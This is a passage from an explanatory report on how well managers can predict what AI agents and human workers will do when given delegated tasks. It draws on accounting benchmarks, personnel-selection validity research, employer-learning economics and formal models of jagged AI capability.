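# Predicting What AI Systems Can and Cannot Do in Delegated Work, Compared with Human Workers

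## What a manager needs to know before delegating

Delegation is the handing of a task to a person or an AI system, with or without a check of the result. Anyone who delegates predicts, usually implicitly, whether the task will be done properly. Employers base their predictions about people on interviews, work samples (tests in which the candidate does a piece of the actual job), past results and a gradual widening of responsibility. These methods rely on regularities in human ability that AI systems often lack. How well anyone can predict what an AI system will and won't manage is therefore a separate question, and the evidence on it is scattered across personnel research, psychology, computer science and the experience of firms.

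Suppose the finance manager of a law firm wants someone to reconcile December's client cost advances, the sums the firm pays on behalf of its clients and expects to get back. This means comparing two records of the same money, the ledger of advances and the firm's general ledger, and explaining or correcting any differences. The manager gives the job first to an accountant who joined three weeks ago, and then to an AI agent.

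The manager knows little about this particular accountant but quite a lot about accountants in general, including that they make mistakes. When Gartner (2024), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 497 people who work in corporate accounting control, 59% reported several financial errors a month and 18% reported errors at least daily, counting their peers' errors as well as their own. Errors were associated with overload. Such self-reports are rough, but they give the manager reason to recheck work finished late on the last evening of the month. The manager can also expect that a newcomer will not know the firm's conventions but will ask about some of them.

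An AI agent is a language model (a system that produces text) running in a loop with tools. The model receives the task and writes a request, for example to open a spreadsheet. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next request. The loop ends when the model writes a message without a request, and that message is the answer.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of accounting work set in invented companies and includes this assignment as an example. The agent, running on Muse-Spark-1.1, made 41 tool calls. It found both balances at zero, confirmed that they matched, checked three supporting totals and caught three mislabelled items worth $2,950. It concluded that the general ledger needed no dollar adjustment, pending a check of two registers kept elsewhere. It missed the main error,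 which was that the firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of as advances. The agent had retrieved the bills for those fees, but it never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the money, and it treated the zero balance as a sign that nothing was missing. It met 11 of the 24 criteria that accounting experts had written for the task.

A new accountant could miss the same $23,500. The manager would have had some idea, though, of when to worry.

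A manager needs to locate the capability boundary, the line between the tasks that a worker or system does reliably enough for the purpose and those that it does not. This line depends on how the work will be used. Errors that would be unacceptable in filed accounts can be tolerable in a reconciliation that a senior colleague reads before anyone acts on it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task, including how severe the consequences of failure are, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether anyone can undo it.

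Reliability is the probability that a worker or system will do a given kind of task acceptably, including when the task is repeated. An accountant or AI agent that gets nine in ten monthly reconciliations right, with errors falling at random, has only a 28% chance of getting through a year without an error (0.9 to the twelfth power). Managers estimate reliability largely from a track record, which is the worker's or system's observed successes and failures on past tasks. How well six months without errors predict the seventh depends on how similar the seventh month's work is to the earlier work.

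Calibration is how closely stated or believed probabilities of success match actual success rates. If an accountant is well calibrated, about 80% of the reconciliations they call "80% certain" should be correct. The same standard applies to the confidence an AI agent reports and to the manager's own expectations. Those expectations can become outdated, since people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy often lag behind its true performance, according to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026).

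### Average quality and foreseeable failure

How good a worker is on average, which tasks the worker fails, and whether anyone can foresee the failures are three separate questions, though people often treat them as one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average over the same mix of roads and weather. System A does worse as the road gets more winding, and system B does worse as the fog thickens. Predicting how C or D will perform requires knowing about both the bends and the fog. E and F fail in patches that follow no simple rule, and perhaps no rule at all. A passenger who knows only the average has no reason to prefer any of the six. A passenger with a map and a weather forecast would choose A or B when the conditions suited it, and would avoid E and F.

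In the accounting test, the best of nine models, Claude-Fable-5, met 56.4% of the experts' criteria across 160 tasks, and 59.4% on the reconciliations. These figures are from July 2026, and newer models have come out since. Benchek and colleagues also made the tasks hard on purpose by keeping the invented companies on which three earlier models had scored low. The average is a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail. Three models that scored at least 13 points lower than Claude-Fable-5 each got ten tasks entirely right that Claude-Fable-5 never did.

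Even a manager who knows the task may not be able to predict the result, because the same agent can succeed on Monday and fail on the same files on Tuesday. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts, but one always succeeds on the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every attempt. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by averaging (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. Over many runs, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0. They ran 15 models five times on every task of two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service, and found that all of them had low outcome consistency. Accuracy had risen rapidly over 24 months of model releases, but a combined score that also covers robustness and the quality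 of the agents' confidence had risen only a little.

Benchek and colleagues ran each accounting task eight times. Muse-Spark-1.1 got 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once, more than any other model, but no model got more than 2.6% fully right all eight times. Part of that gap probably comes from grading errors. Another language model graded the answers, and in a trial against human experts it wrongly rejected about one in forty of the criteria that the experts judged met. If those errors were independent, an agent that did a ten-criterion task perfectly every time would be marked fully right in all eight runs only about one time in eight. The errors are probably not fully independent, because the same grader will tend to repeat its mistakes, but the agents are still likely to be somewhat more consistent than the 2.6% suggests.

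### What hiring takes for granted

Hiring concentrates on the training, experience and specialist skill that set candidates apart. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that this works because adults usually share basic abilities such as perception, memory, reasoning and communication. Interviewers therefore don't test whether an accountant can count the items on a page or keep an instruction in mind for an hour. Managers can also infer basic abilities from advanced ones, since someone who can explain the accounting treatment of a lease can presumably read the lease.

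*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI, adds that delegation between people relies on shared context, unwritten professional norms and the other person's ability to notice an ambiguous request. Bara holds that an AI agent cannot recognise when a task is underspecified in ways that matter, a strong claim presented without field data. The accounting test can't settle it either, because Benchek and colleagues left out every task that required a human in the loop and so didn't test whether the AI knew when to ask.

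An AI system that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easier one. Claude-Fable-5, the model that came top in accounting, solved only 3 of the 85 puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of visual tasks such as counting regions or the loops in a tangle. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9, while three people averaged 96.1%. Three people and five puzzles of each type make a small test, but the gap is too wide to be explained by sample size. The six models also tended to succeed on different puzzles, so experience with one is a weak guide to another. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, describes the same unevenness more broadly, with general-purpose models that can excel in complex contexts but fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space.

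This is usually called jaggedness, meaning uneven performance across tasks that look similar or equally difficult to people. It is less surprising given how differently people and AI systems acquire skills. People learn to see, count and talk long before they learn accountancy, which builds on those earlier skills. Prunty and colleagues write that AI systems do not share people's evolutionary history, development or cognitive architecture. Nothing in a language model's training guarantees that it will learn the skills people find elementary before harder ones, or at all.

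*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, attributes 85% of the leading agents' erroneous attempts to misread instructions or a lack of professional judgment, and only 13% to faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For example, some agents paid staff the full monthly salary twice a month. Among the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer construction errors but no fewer misreadings, and a reviewer has to go back to the instructions to catch a misreading.

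The tone of an AI agent's answer may not help a manager spot a mistake. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), an agent had to look up when the contracts of three employees in a fraud investigation expired, and file an alert naming those whose contracts expired before a set date. It retrieved all three dates and recovered when the system rejected one of its entries, but then reasoned incorrectly. Its answer was fluent and confident, whereas a manager might have noticed some hesitation in a human colleague.

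### When the weaker system is easier to deploy

Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system is much more deployable than a more accurate one if identifiable features of the task predict its failures but not the other's. They offer this as reasoning rather than a measured result, so it is worth checking with a calculation.

Suppose a firm has 100 reconciliations that each take an accountant three hours. Agent A gets 80 right and fails on exactly the 20 that involve foreign currency. The manager gives those 20 to staff, which takes 60 hours, and accepts the agent's work on the other 80. Agent B gets 90 right, but nobody can tell which ten are wrong without checking. If a proper check takes an hour and catches every error, checking all 100 and redoing the ten failures takes 130 hours. The manager could skip the check and leave ten errors in the books, but that takes less time than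 using agent A only if each error takes less than six hours to fix later.

The ranking reverses when checking is quick. If each reconciliation takes six minutes to check, agent B needs only 40 hours of human work. Predictability is therefore most valuable when results take a long time to check and uncorrected errors do serious damage. The argument also makes the strong assumption that the manager has the foreign-currency rule right and that it will still hold next month.

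Knowing where a system fails can also point to a repair. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had six models turn bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts into journal entries and a final balance sheet. No model got more than 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. For four of the six, much of the trouble came from adding up the entries. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were correct in 6.7% of cases, but when the researchers ran its entries through a conventional ledger program, 47.3% of the resulting balance sheets were correct. A manager who knows this can have the program do the adding up. A ledger program won't fix wrong citations, though, and in one set of runs, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong supporting documents.

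Human review can catch an AI system's mistakes, but how well it works depends on the reviewer. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes a study in which senior accountants stepped in when the AI system's confidence dropped, while junior staff more often accepted output at face value even when the system had flagged it as uncertain. An AI system has to be more reliable if nobody will review its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may make it a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

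### Where a manager can look for evidence

For human workers, personnel researchers measure how well interviews, work samples and other methods predict later job performance. Theorists ask the more basic question of when past successes support any prediction about the next task.

Laboratory experiments measure how accurately people predict what a person or an AI system will get right. Experiments on real work, including the study of consultants that introduced the phrase "jagged frontier", show how using AI affects people's work on tasks inside and outside the AI's capabilities. Tests with human baselines, which people and AI systems both take, show a manager how the two compare on those tasks. For tasks that nobody has tested, researchers have begun to build capability profiles, which estimate a system's level on several separate abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory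 and Predictive Power* (2025) applies this approach to language models.

A manager can ask an accountant or an AI agent how sure they are of a result, which helps to the extent that their confidence matches how often they are right. Records of delegated work come closest to the manager's own situation because they cover real tasks in the proportions that occur in practice, but they exist only after someone has handed over the work.

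## Personnel research: how well employers predict what people can do

Even with the best methods available, employers predict job performance only moderately well. Their predictions are most accurate when the evidence resembles the job, and they get worse when the job changes. For a manager choosing between an accountant and an AI agent, this is the realistic standard for predictions about the agent, because predictions about the accountant are also imperfect.

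### What a validity coefficient measures

A validity coefficient is the correlation between a selection measure, such as an interview score, and later job performance, which is usually rated by a supervisor. It is 0 if the scores have no linear relation to performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. A firm can measure it by scoring applicants, hiring some of them and rating their work a year later. Most researchers save time by testing people who already work at the firm.

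The best single methods reach a correlation of about 0.4 with job performance. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) converts correlations into probabilities, which most people find easier to understand. Fathers' and sons' heights, for example, correlate at 0.40, so a man whose father is taller than average has a 63% chance of being taller than average himself. If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, the same calculation gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score is also the better worker. The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. For a structured interview, with *r* at 0.42, the chance is 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

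An interview is better at screening out weak candidates than at separating two strong ones. Two finalists are rarely a random pair, because both have usually done well. If their scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the higher scorer has a 53% chance of being the better worker. If they differ by two standard deviations, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the top 2%, the chance is 74%.

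Supervisors' ratings are also unreliable. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, cite an average correlation of 0.61 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee, and only 0.46 when the employee is a manager. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed validity by the square root of the agreement between raters, which turns an observed 0.33 into 0.42 if the agreement is 0.61. The 64% is therefore the chance that the candidate who interviewed better is actually the better worker, and the firm's own ratings would agree with the interview less often.

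Researchers disagree about how much of a performance rating reflects the worker. In *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue that selection tests can predict only the part of a rating that is due to the person rated, because the rest involves supervisors the applicant has not yet met. They estimate that this part accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, and they would scale up the usual measures of test effectiveness accordingly. A rejoinder, *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, defends the usual measures.

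### The revised figures

For more than two decades, the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which has over 6,500 citations. Sackett and colleagues compared those figures with new estimates, most of which they first published in 2022. Both sets draw on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies.

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Revised estimate | Value that 90% of settings should exceed | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
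|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from past data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 62% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

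The last column applies the formula above to the revised estimates. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme. An unstructured interview is more like a conversation and predicts much less. Years of experience, which many job advertisements ask for, predict almost nothing on average.

The figure for cognitive ability has since fallen further. The 0.31 is based on twentieth-century data, and Sackett and colleagues report 0.23 from an early analysis of studies done since 2000. The published version of that analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), reports 0.22 from 153 samples and 40,740 people. Sackett and colleagues relay a possible explanation that manufacturing jobs dominated the old data, whereas employers now also judge people on teamwork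 and other things that depend less on reasoning.

Firms have to build most of the methods at the top of the table for a particular job. Assessment centres (0.33), in which candidates work through simulated tasks, usually for a managerial post, also belong in this group. Personnel researchers distinguish samples, which are pieces of the behaviour the job requires, from signs, which are general traits that someone believes it requires. On these figures, samples are better predictors than signs. A cognitive test is a sign, and its use across many jobs relies on the ability model, the assumption that success rises with one general ability and falls with task difficulty.

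But a firm can't give a work sample to someone who hasn't yet learned the work. For jobs that begin with long and expensive training, Sackett and colleagues still regard cognitive ability as the best available predictor of how well people will learn. They caution that nobody has yet rechecked the older figures on predicting learning for the flaw they found in the others.

Employers can also combine methods. On the revised figures, a weighted combination of six common ones (a cognitive test, a biographical questionnaire, a measure of conscientiousness, a structured interview, an integrity test and a test of judgement in workplace situations) has a validity of 0.61. An employer using it would rank two random applicants correctly 71% of the time. Dropping the cognitive test lowers the validity only to 0.56, whereas on the older figures the same change cut it from 0.66 to 0.46.

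### The dispute over range restriction

Much of the drop from the 1998 figures comes from a single statistical decision about correcting for range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high scores on a test, its staff will have similar scores. The test then explains little of why some of them work better than others, and the correlation between scores and job performance is lower among staff than it would be among applicants. Researchers correct for this because employers want to know how well the test works on applicants.

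The correction is larger when the staff's scores are less spread out relative to the applicants'. In the simplest case, where the firm hired on that test alone, the corrected correlation is *rU*/√(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)), where *r* is the correlation among staff and *U* is the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the staff. A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.41 if the staff's scores are 70% as spread out as the applicants', but only 0.31 if they are 95% as spread out.

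Few studies report both spreads, so earlier meta-analyses took an average from those that did and applied it to the rest. Sackett and colleagues object that the figures behind this average come from studies that tested applicants and followed them up, where restriction can be severe. About 80% of the studies tested existing staff, whom the firm had almost never hired using that test.

The firm hired those people on some basis, which can indirectly narrow the range of their scores on the new test. If a firm takes the top tenth of applicants on one measure, and that measure correlates at 0.5 with the new test, the spread of scores on the new test shrinks by about 11%. At a correlation of 0.7, it shrinks by 23%. Sackett and colleagues say that different kinds of selection measure almost always correlate below 0.5, and they conclude that it is better not to correct for range restriction when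 nobody knows its degree.

Critics think this discards too much. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that firms select for ability even without testing for it, through educational requirements and interviews, and that people tend to take jobs that suit their abilities. A firm's accountants are therefore more alike in ability than the public, however they were hired. Kulikowski also objects that the 1998 figure for cognitive ability was for jobs of medium complexity, while the new one combines all levels, even though ability matters more in complex jobs.

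Other objections are more statistical. If restriction were much worse in studies of applicants than in studies of staff, the applicant studies should show lower uncorrected correlations, but older reviews found the two about equal. Researchers also disagree about the right comparison group. Much of the old evidence on cognitive tests comes from a US Employment Service test battery, and Hunter corrected it for restriction by comparing the spread of scores within each job with the spread across all workers. Sackett and colleagues distrust comparisons with the general population, because people who apply for the same job may already resemble each other. But Sackett and Ostgaard found in 1994 that applicants' scores were on average only 10% less spread out than those of the workforce, which suggests that Hunter's comparison isn't far off.

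*Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) is a reply to Oh, Le and Roth, who had raised several of these points. It describes substantial range restriction as uncommon among the studies used in meta-analyses. That is a judgement about hundreds of old studies, most of which don't record how the firm had hired its staff, so we may never know whether it is right.

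The answer matters a good deal to anyone who sells cognitive tests, but it makes less difference to how predictable people are. If the critics are right and the old correlation of 0.51 stands, the higher scorer of two random applicants is the better worker 67% of the time, instead of 60%.

### The spread between settings

How well a hiring method predicts job performance differs widely between firms. For structured interviews, the correlation with performance ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so the chance of ranking two random applicants correctly could be 56% in one firm and 73% in another. Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the average as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24.

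Some of this variation comes from how well a method is developed and applied. Assessment centres predict better when psychologists and managers assess candidates together than when either group works alone. Some comes from differences in what firms count as performance, which may include helping colleagues or avoiding misconduct. Kulikowski adds that there is no standard structured interview to buy, so a small employer who reads that structured interviews work best still has to develop a good one. Structured interviews have also been studied less than cognitive tests, with 105 studies of 7,864 people compared with 884 studies of 88,894 people.

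An employer who dislikes risk might therefore compare methods by the bottom of their ranges. The biographical questionnaire does better than the structured interview on that measure (0.26 against 0.18), although the questionnaire's average is lower.

The law firm probably could not find out how well its own interview predicts job performance. If it hires three accountants a year, it will have 30 results after a decade, and an observed correlation of 0.42 among 30 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.68. Small employers therefore have to rely on evidence from other employers' hiring.

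### What employers learn by watching

Once someone has started work, the employer has better evidence than any interview provides. Sackett and colleagues mention a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers in which the number of items a cashier processed per minute in one week correlated at 0.80, on average, with the number in another week. By the formula above, the faster of two cashiers in one week has about an 80% chance of being the faster in another. Scanning groceries is unusually repetitive and easy to measure, so this is close to the best prediction a track record can give.

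However, it matters what the employer watches. In a large research programme in the 1980s, the US Army had soldiers carry out set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off each step. Most people try hard when they are being watched, so such a test measures maximum performance, the level a person can reach with full effort. An employer who delegates routine work mostly gets typical performance, which also depends on how hard the person tries from day to day. A probation period in which the manager checks everything has the same weakness.

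Few jobs produce a clear weekly measure of output, so economists have estimated indirectly how fast employers learn about people. Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, found that employers' initial errors about a worker's productivity halve within three years. Lange estimated this from wages and a piece of information that the researcher has and employers don't.

Researchers running a large US survey gave the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a test of cognitive skills, to young people born between 1957 and 1964. Employers never saw the scores, so they had to base starting wages on what they could see, such as schooling. If employers then learned who was actually productive, wages should have moved closer to the test scores with each year of experience, and schooling should have counted for less.

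As workers gain experience, their pay depends more on their test scores and less on their schooling. In the updated figures in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning* (Ablay and Lange, 2022), a test score one standard deviation higher brings no extra pay at the start of a career, but the estimated premium rises towards about 17% in the long run. The premium for each year of schooling roughly halves. The speed of this shift can be used to estimate how fast employers learn. If κ measures how informative one year of work is, the share of employers' initial error that remains after *t* years is (1 − κ)/(1 + (*t* − 1)κ), and half the error is gone after (1 − κ)/κ years. With κ at 0.253, that is three years. Removing three quarters of the error takes about nine years, and removing 90% takes 27, because each further year adds less to what employers already know.

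The inference makes two strong assumptions, that wages equal expected productivity and that rival employers share what they learn. The estimate therefore describes the labour market as a whole. A single manager who sees a new accountant's reconciliation every month may learn much faster how well that accountant does reconciliations.

The three-year estimate also changes with the workers and data used. For Americans born between 1980 and 1984, Ablay and Lange find that halving the error takes about eight years if they infer it from test scores, and 15 if they infer it from schooling. With data on the same group for up to 20 years of experience instead of 17, the test-score estimate falls to about five years. Estimates for Norwegian men are seven years from test scores and one year from schooling. A study that used two large Japanese manufacturers' own performance evaluations found three to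 six years.

Other research on the older American group suggests that employers already know most of what there is to know about college graduates when they hire them, but learn about high-school graduates on the job.

### When the job changes

When a firm promotes someone who has done one job well, it tests how far their track record carries over to different work. According to the Peter principle, which began as satire in 1969, organisations promote people for excelling in their current jobs and so pass over those who would make the best managers.

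*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) used records from 131 US firms to study promotions. The firms all used the same sales software, and the records covered 38,843 sales workers between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. A worker with twice the sales of an otherwise similar colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month, and being the top seller in a team raised the chance further.

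Benson and colleagues measured how good the new managers were by comparing the same salespeople's sales under different managers. A manager gets a high score if salespeople sell more under that manager than under others. This avoids giving managers credit for inheriting a strong team.

Among salespeople who were promoted, those who had sold more tended to be worse managers. Twice the sales before promotion predicted 6.1% lower sales for each subordinate afterwards. For a typical team of five, the difference adds up to nearly a third of one worker's sales. The relationship is weak and only just distinguishable from chance. Past sales, experience and teamwork together explain less than 4% of the differences between managers.

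This pattern could also arise without firms making a mistake. A mediocre seller who gets promoted presumably has some other strength that the firm noticed, so comparing only promoted people would make weak sellers look like good managers. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline cases, people who were promoted only because their firm happened to be promoting many others that month. If firms held everyone to the same standard of managerial promise, these borderline managers should be equally good regardless of their past sales. Instead, those from the top third of sellers did far worse as managers than those from the bottom third. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce one like it.

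Benson and colleagues estimate that firms could have raised the average quality of their new managers by 30% if they had promoted purely for managerial potential. The firms' own records showed who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues. Those people tended to become better managers, though this result is statistically weaker. Firms were slightly less likely to promote them.

The firms may still have had good reasons to promote their best sellers. The prospect of promotion makes people sell harder, and a firm that passed over its best sellers might lose more in sales than it gained from better management. Firms whose managers led large teams put less weight on sales when they promoted, which is consistent with their knowing about the trade-off. But a sales record doesn't predict how well someone will manage. Sales managers spend most of their time on coaching, planning and administration,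 and the record contains little about any of these.

### Entrusting one activity at a time

Hospitals constantly have to decide when junior doctors are ready for new kinds of work, and an early mistake can kill someone. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed in 2005 that supervisors should decide this separately for each kind of work. A training programme lists what ten Cate calls entrustable professional activities. These are units of work, such as handing over patients at the end of a shift, that a supervisor can leave to a trainee once the trainee is ready.

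For each activity the supervisor decides how much supervision the trainee still needs. The usual scale has five levels:

1. The trainee watches.
2. The trainee does the work with the supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee works alone, with a supervisor who can come quickly.
4. The trainee works without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A second-year trainee might be rated level 4 for handing over patients but only level 2 for putting in a central line. There is no overall grade, so a high rating on one task doesn't count toward the other. Supervisors using the scale also judge whether they would leave the room while the trainee does the task, which is more concrete than giving a mark out of ten.

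It is still a supervisor's opinion, however, and supervisors differ. If they agreed about trainees only as well as raters agree about managers, at 0.46, a single opinion would be a poor basis for letting someone work alone. Averaging three independent opinions would raise the reliability to about 0.72, and averaging five would raise it to about 0.81. This is a reason to separate a supervisor's decision on a night shift, which covers one patient, from the decision to let a trainee do an activity unsupervised from then on, which should draw on many observations by several people.

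Even many observations leave the rate of rare failures uncertain. A trainee who has done 20 handovers without a serious error could still have an error rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supervisors can't wait for hundreds of cases, so they look for other evidence. They consider whether the trainee tells the truth about mistakes and asks for help in time, and asking in time depends partly on how well people judge their own limits. They also talk through a case the trainee has just handled and ask what the trainee would have done if the patient had been older or taking a different drug.

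## Theory: when past performance predicts the next task

Managers can usually assume that a person's ability is fairly general, so that success on one task is evidence about the next. Without that assumption, the same track record supports much narrower conclusions.

### The ability model

Test designers usually write the ability model, with its single general ability, as a logistic curve:

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* − *d*)))

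Here *p* is the chance of success, *a* is the worker's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the task, measured on the same scale as ability. A worker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one point above the difficulty, and to 88% when it is two points above.

Suppose a new accountant is either strong (*a* = 2) or weak (*a* = 0), and the manager thinks the two are equally likely. The manager then sees the accountant attempt one task.

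| Task | Strong accountant succeeds | Weak accountant succeeds | Chance the accountant is weak, after a failure | Chance the accountant is strong, after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*d* = −2) | 98% | 88% | 87% | 53% |
| Hard (*d* = 2) | 50% | 12% | 64% | 81% |

Failing the easy task is much stronger evidence that an accountant is weak than failing the hard one. A weak accountant is 6.6 times as likely as a strong one to fail the easy task, but only 1.8 times as likely to fail the hard task, which strong accountants often fail too. Passing the hard task is good evidence that an accountant is strong, but passing the easy one is little evidence because almost everyone passes it.

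*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) uses this model to describe how people judge both one another and AI systems. The model describes even people only roughly. In the personnel research, scores on cognitive tests, the nearest thing to a measure of general ability, correlate at 0.31 or less with job performance. But the model is accurate enough that a manager who sees an accountant fail to add a column of figures is right to worry about that accountant's lease accounting.

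The inference is valid only if *d* is the task's difficulty for the worker being judged. Suppose a task, perhaps counting the loops in a tangle, has a difficulty of −2 for people and 2 for an AI system. If the system fails, a manager who was 50% sure it was weak should become 64% sure, but one who uses the human difficulty becomes 87% sure. The same mistake can also make the manager overrate the system. If it passes a task that is hard for people but easy for AI, the manager becomes 81% sure that it is strong, when 53% would be right.

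Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems and measured human difficulty as the share of people who got each problem wrong. The system solved 82% of the problems, against 67% for the average person, but its success was uncorrelated with human difficulty. It therefore did worse than people on the problems people find easy. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux say the result doesn't describe the best systems. But it shows that a system can do better than people on average and still fail in a pattern that a teacher wouldn't expect.

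The ability model assumes that workers differ in a single ability, so a worker who is better at one task is better at all of them. Dreyfuss and Raux apply this model to a firm with two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard, each of which it can give to a person or an AI system. They assume that the firm keeps projecting human difficulty onto the AI, however many results it sees. Such a firm ends up using AI for both tasks or neither, even if using it for only one would be most profitable. When it sees the AI do better on the hard task, it concludes that the AI has more ability and must be better at the easy one too. Experiments can test whether real people project difficulty in this way.

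A manager could try to keep the ability model by measuring task difficulty separately for AI. That would fix the problem in the example above, but the manager would still be assuming that AI systems have the same ranking from weakest to strongest on every task. Dreyfuss and Raux describe whether they do as largely an open question. The accounting test fits poorly with a single ranking, because weaker models completed some tasks that the leader never got fully right.

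### Knowledge with gaps in it

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) drops the idea of general ability. The model treats jaggedness as an information problem, in which the user knows roughly how good the system is on average but not how good it is at the task at hand.

Tasks can be pictured as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct answer, which is a number. This number goes up and down at random along the line, in a pattern called Brownian motion, so nearby tasks have similar answers and distant tasks may have very different ones.

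The AI system has the correct answer at randomly scattered points along the line. For a task between two of these points, it reads its answer off a straight line joining the two known answers, which is the best possible estimate given what it has. If the task lies at *x*, between known points at *u* and *v*, the expected squared error is (*x* − *u*)(*v* − *x*)/(*v* − *u*). This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over the gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

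Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge. Its pylons are the known points, and its spans are the gaps between them. Longer spans sag more. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. An engineer who lists the spans finds an average length of 5 metres. Someone who walks across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why most passengers can be on crowded buses even when most buses are half empty.

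The effect is even stronger when the known points are scattered entirely at random. The gap around a task is then, on average, twice as long as the average gap, and the average error is twice what someone would calculate from the average gap.

Suppose the walker can tolerate an average span of 6 metres and can't see the pylons. This walker should stay off the bridge, although the engineer's figure of 5 looks safe. Gans calls a user in this position blind, and shows that a blind user should adopt an AI system only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ), where *q* is the squared error at which using the system is no better than doing without it, and λ is the number of known points per unit of length. High stakes and expensive checking make *q* smaller.

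A user who can see the pylons does much better, because they can cross the short spans and go round the long ones. In the random version of the model, a system can be so poor that a blind user would gain exactly nothing from it. Gans's formulas imply that a user who could see each task's expected error would still hand over about 62% of tasks to that system, and would gain about a third of what a perfect system would give. In the model, then, knowing where a system works can be valuable before the system is good enough for general use. This knowledge becomes less valuable as the system improves, because there are fewer tasks to avoid.

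Developers improve AI systems mainly by making them larger and training them on more data, which Gans represents as adding known points. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, to 1 or 4 metres. The walker's average falls to 3.4 metres, so even a blind walker should now cross. But the walker still spends 80% of the time on the long spans, which are still four times as long as the short ones. When points fall at random, adding more shortens the gaps without evening them out, so the system improves everywhere but remains as uneven as before.

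Spacing the points evenly also helps. If the original pylons stood 5 metres apart, the walker's average gap would be 5 metres instead of 6.8, and the blind walker could cross without any new pylons. In the random version, perfectly even spacing helps the average user as much as doubling the number of points. A developer can move in this direction by collecting data where a system is known to fail. If developers aim new training at the worst gaps, the gaps will even out, so the persistence of jaggedness is as much an assumption about how developers spend their effort as it is a result.

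Gans argues that published test scores resemble the engineer's average and so make systems look better than users will find them. This depends on how the test samples its tasks. A test that takes one task from each gap gives the engineer's 5 metres, but a test that draws tasks at random from the whole line gives 6.8 metres, the same as the user in Gans's model finds. Some tests err in the other direction, such as the accounting test, which kept the companies on which earlier models had done badly. Users' tasks may not be spread evenly along the line either. Common tasks probably appear often both in training data and at work, and a user who mostly has common tasks will meet fewer long gaps than the model predicts.

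The manager can't use the model to find the gaps. The model also assumes that tasks close together on the line are similar for the AI system. A reconciliation in dollars and one in euros may look alike to an accountant but be very different for the AI system.

### What a clean record is worth

A manager who can't see the gaps can still count failures. If an agent's true failure rate is *f* and its runs are independent, the chance that it does *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *f*) to the power *n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*.

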